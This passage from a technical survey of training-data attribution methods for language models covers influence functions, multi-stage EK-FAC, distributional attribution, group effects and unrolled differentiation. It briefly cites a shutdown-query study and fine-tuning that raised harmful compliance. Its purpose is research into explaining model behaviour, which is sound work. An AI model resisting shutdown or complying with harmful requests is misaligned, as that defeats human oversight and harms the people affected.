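"Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?" gives a third reason for the failures, which it considers the most fundamental: changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13 and barely affected its safety. Fine-tuning on harmful data also moved them by 0.13, but compliance with harmful requests rose by 91 percentage points. The distance therefore doesn't predict the change in behavior, but influence scores don't use the distance. They take the dot product of the parameter change and the query's gradient, so two changes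 of equal length can have very different scores. A stronger objection would be that the query, the log-probability of one harmful answer, doesn't measure how readily the model complies with harmful requests in general.

### Tracing a fine-tuned answer to pretraining

A fine-tuned model's answers also depend on its pretraining text, but the usual formula covers one training stage. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extended EK-FAC influence to both stages. They describe fine-tuning as minimizing the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{pt}\|^2$, for moving away from the pretrained parameters $\theta^{pt}$. The score of a pretraining text $z$ is then

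$$\nabla f(\theta^{ft})^\top\,\big(\mathbf{H}_{ft}+\alpha\mathbf{I}\big)^{-1}\,\mathbf{H}_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{pt}(z,\theta^{pt}),$$

where $\theta^{ft}$ are the fine-tuned parameters and each $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian of one stage's loss. Their sign convention is the opposite of the one used by Grosse and colleagues.

The first inverse from the right estimates how the text changes the pretrained parameters, and the second estimates how much of that change remains after fine-tuning. If the pretrained parameters move by $\delta$ in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, the fine-tuned parameters move by $\frac{\alpha}{h+\alpha}\delta$. With $h = 9\alpha$, a tenth of the change remains. In directions that the fine-tuning data doesn't constrain ($h=0$), all of it does. The printed formula omits the constant factor $\alpha$ from the numerator, which affects the size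 of the scores but not their ranking.

Bao and colleagues fit EK-FAC once for each stage and include the attention weights. To avoid scanning all the pretraining data, they first select documents whose embeddings are close to the query's. On their own fact-tracing benchmark, the two-stage scores did better than single-stage ones. They also applied the method to dolly-v2-3b, a public instruction-tuned model.

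The penalty is a modeling assumption added afterwards, since ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. It accounts for the starting point but not the optimizer's path. Like TF-IDF, the embedding filter can remove influential text about a different subject, and Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments suggest that there can be a lot of such text.

### Differences between training runs

Training a model twice on the same data gives two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. According to *f-INE* (2025), influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (a method that adds up gradient products over training checkpoints) all give inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changes. The 2023 scans used one trained model of each size, so we don't know whether the scene with Hal would still rank first for the shutdown query if Anthropic retrained the 52-billion-parameter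 model with its data in another order.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that attribution should describe the whole distribution of models that a dataset can produce. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions produced with and without it. This difference might be a shift in the average, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

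Which example counts as most influential can depend on whether influence is measured on the average prediction or on its variability across training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions far more variable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal would reduce the variance of a measurement, and retraining confirmed the effect. The linear datamodeling score can't detect changes in variance because it compares only averages.

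They also reinterpret the failures that Basu and colleagues reported, writing that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". For illustration, suppose that removing an example lowers the loss on a query by 0.01, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimating the difference in average loss with a standard error of 0.005 takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. Comparing one run with the example to one without it would mostly measure chance, even if the influence estimate were perfect.

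Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of leave-one-out results well in a small setting. This supports using influence functions to estimate an average over runs, but a company explaining the behavior of a model it has already deployed has only one run. Averaging scores over several models helped on small networks, but here it would require several pretraining runs.

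### Groups of examples

Removing a group of training examples can have an effect much larger than the sum of its members' scores. Even exact leave-one-out scores would miss this group effect, which *Under the Influence* lists among the reasons to doubt the leave-one-out target itself.

Influence estimates can greatly understate the effect of removing a group of redundant examples. Suppose one parameter $w$ records a fact, 50 documents each pull it toward 1 with loss $\frac12(w-1)^2$, and a penalty of $\frac12w^2$ pulls it toward 0. The total loss is lowest at $w = 50/51$, or about 0.98. Each document's gradient there is $-1/51$ and the total curvature is 51, so the influence formula predicts that removing one document lowers $w$ by $1/51^2$, about 0.0004. The 50 predictions add up to 0.019, but removing all 50 documents lowers $w$ to 0, a drop of 0.98, which is 51 times as large.

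As in the example of the mean, the formula holds the curvature fixed, but here the documents supply nearly all of it. Subtracting the group's curvature before inverting leaves a curvature of 1 and gives the exact answer, $50\times\frac{1}{51}\div 1\approx 0.98$. In a language model, this would mean refitting EK-FAC on the remaining data for each group we want to test. That is feasible for a few groups, but someone has to choose them first, and a scan that ranks single passages may give all 50 documents scores too low to notice.

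### How far the methods agree

The choice between attribution methods would matter less if they ranked training data in much the same way. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients (with or without an inverse Hessian), the model's internal states, separate embedding models, or word overlap. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 model-dataset combinations.

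They measured agreement in three ways. The first checks whether documents that one method represents as close together are also close under another. The second is the rank correlation between the two methods' scores. The third tests whether the difference between two documents' scores under one method predicts which document the other method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

Methods of the same kind generally agreed with each other more than with other methods, and this pattern was stable across models and datasets. Agreement between methods of different kinds was low. Prediction accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same kind, and among the other pairs only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65 per cent. Schoenegger and Roth advise against using a method of one kind as a low-compute first filter for a method of another, which is how influence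 scans use TF-IDF and embedding filters.

The scores from plain gradient methods and from the version with an inverse Hessian had negligible rank correlation, but each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the Hessian changes the scores while preserving information about which of two documents matters more. However, the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative. If the two rankings were similar for some queries and reversed for others, the correlations would average out to about zero and the predictions would still be accurate. The plain gradient would then be a poor substitute, because a user wouldn't know for which queries to reverse the ranking.

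The study did no retraining to test the scores, so it can't show which method is right. A random sample of 1,000 documents also contains few of the extreme scores that a scan is meant to find. But the closest matches did reveal some causes of disagreement. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, while gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents with a similar structure or kind of response.

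### Following the training run

Several of these failures arise because the formula uses only the final model. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the parameters through training and tracks how each step would have changed if one example had counted for less. Write $\mathbf{r}_t$ for the resulting change in the parameters after $t$ steps, per unit of weight removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the update for stochastic gradient descent as

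$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = (\mathbf{I}-\eta\mathbf{H}_t)\,\mathbf{r}_t + \frac{\eta}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the batch size, $\mathbf{H}_t$ is the Hessian on the current batch, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if that batch contains the example $z$ and 0 otherwise. The last term adds the example's direct effect whenever the model trains on it. The first term shrinks earlier effects in steep directions, where later training corrects them.

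The connection with influence functions is easiest to see with one parameter. Assume that the curvature $h$ and the example's gradient $g$ never change, and that the example is in every batch. After $T$ steps,

$$r_T = \frac{g}{Bh}\Big(1-(1-\eta h)^T\Big).$$

As $T$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and leaves $g/h$, which is the influence formula apart from the batch size. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, a direction with a curvature of 10 has effectively reached this limit, but one with a curvature of 0.01 has covered only about 1 per cent of the distance. Short training therefore acts like damping, except that the learning rate and number of steps determine the amount.

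Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. If training continues long enough with shrinking steps and settles at a local minimum, the unrolled result converges to the influence function plus a part in directions that have no curvature. In a small regression task, this extra part was negligible, and the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90 per cent late in training. The theorem is more realistic than the classical derivation because it allows more than one minimum, but it still requires convergence, and developers usually stop pretraining a language model well before that.

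Unrolling should therefore be more accurate for unfinished training, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that it tends to do better than influence functions in experiments. It can also capture some of the interaction between layers. In the network with output $uv$, the effect of an example on $u$ grows as $v$ grows, and unrolling tracks $v$ during training. Unrolling is still a derivative, so it doesn't solve the problem of large groups.

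SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each. A formula like the one above then covers a whole segment, with EK-FAC supplying the curvature. SOURCE suits models that haven't converged, and it can treat fine-tuning as a separate segment. It needs checkpoints saved throughout training, each with its own curvature fit and its own gradients for every candidate text, so using six checkpoints would take roughly six times the computation of an ordinary scan.

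MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, avoids these simplifications by differentiating through the training run itself. They call its estimates near-optimal. It predicts what would happen if the same run were repeated with the same random choices, so it suits questions about one particular model but does not account for variation between runs.

*Under the Influence* left out both methods because they scale poorly to many queries. Working forwards through training requires a separate $\mathbf{r}$, as large as the model, for every candidate text. Working backwards from the answer handles all the texts together but requires a new pass through the whole training run for each query. Ruis and colleagues used 80 queries per model, so repeating their study with the backward method would take 80 passes through pretraining for each model.
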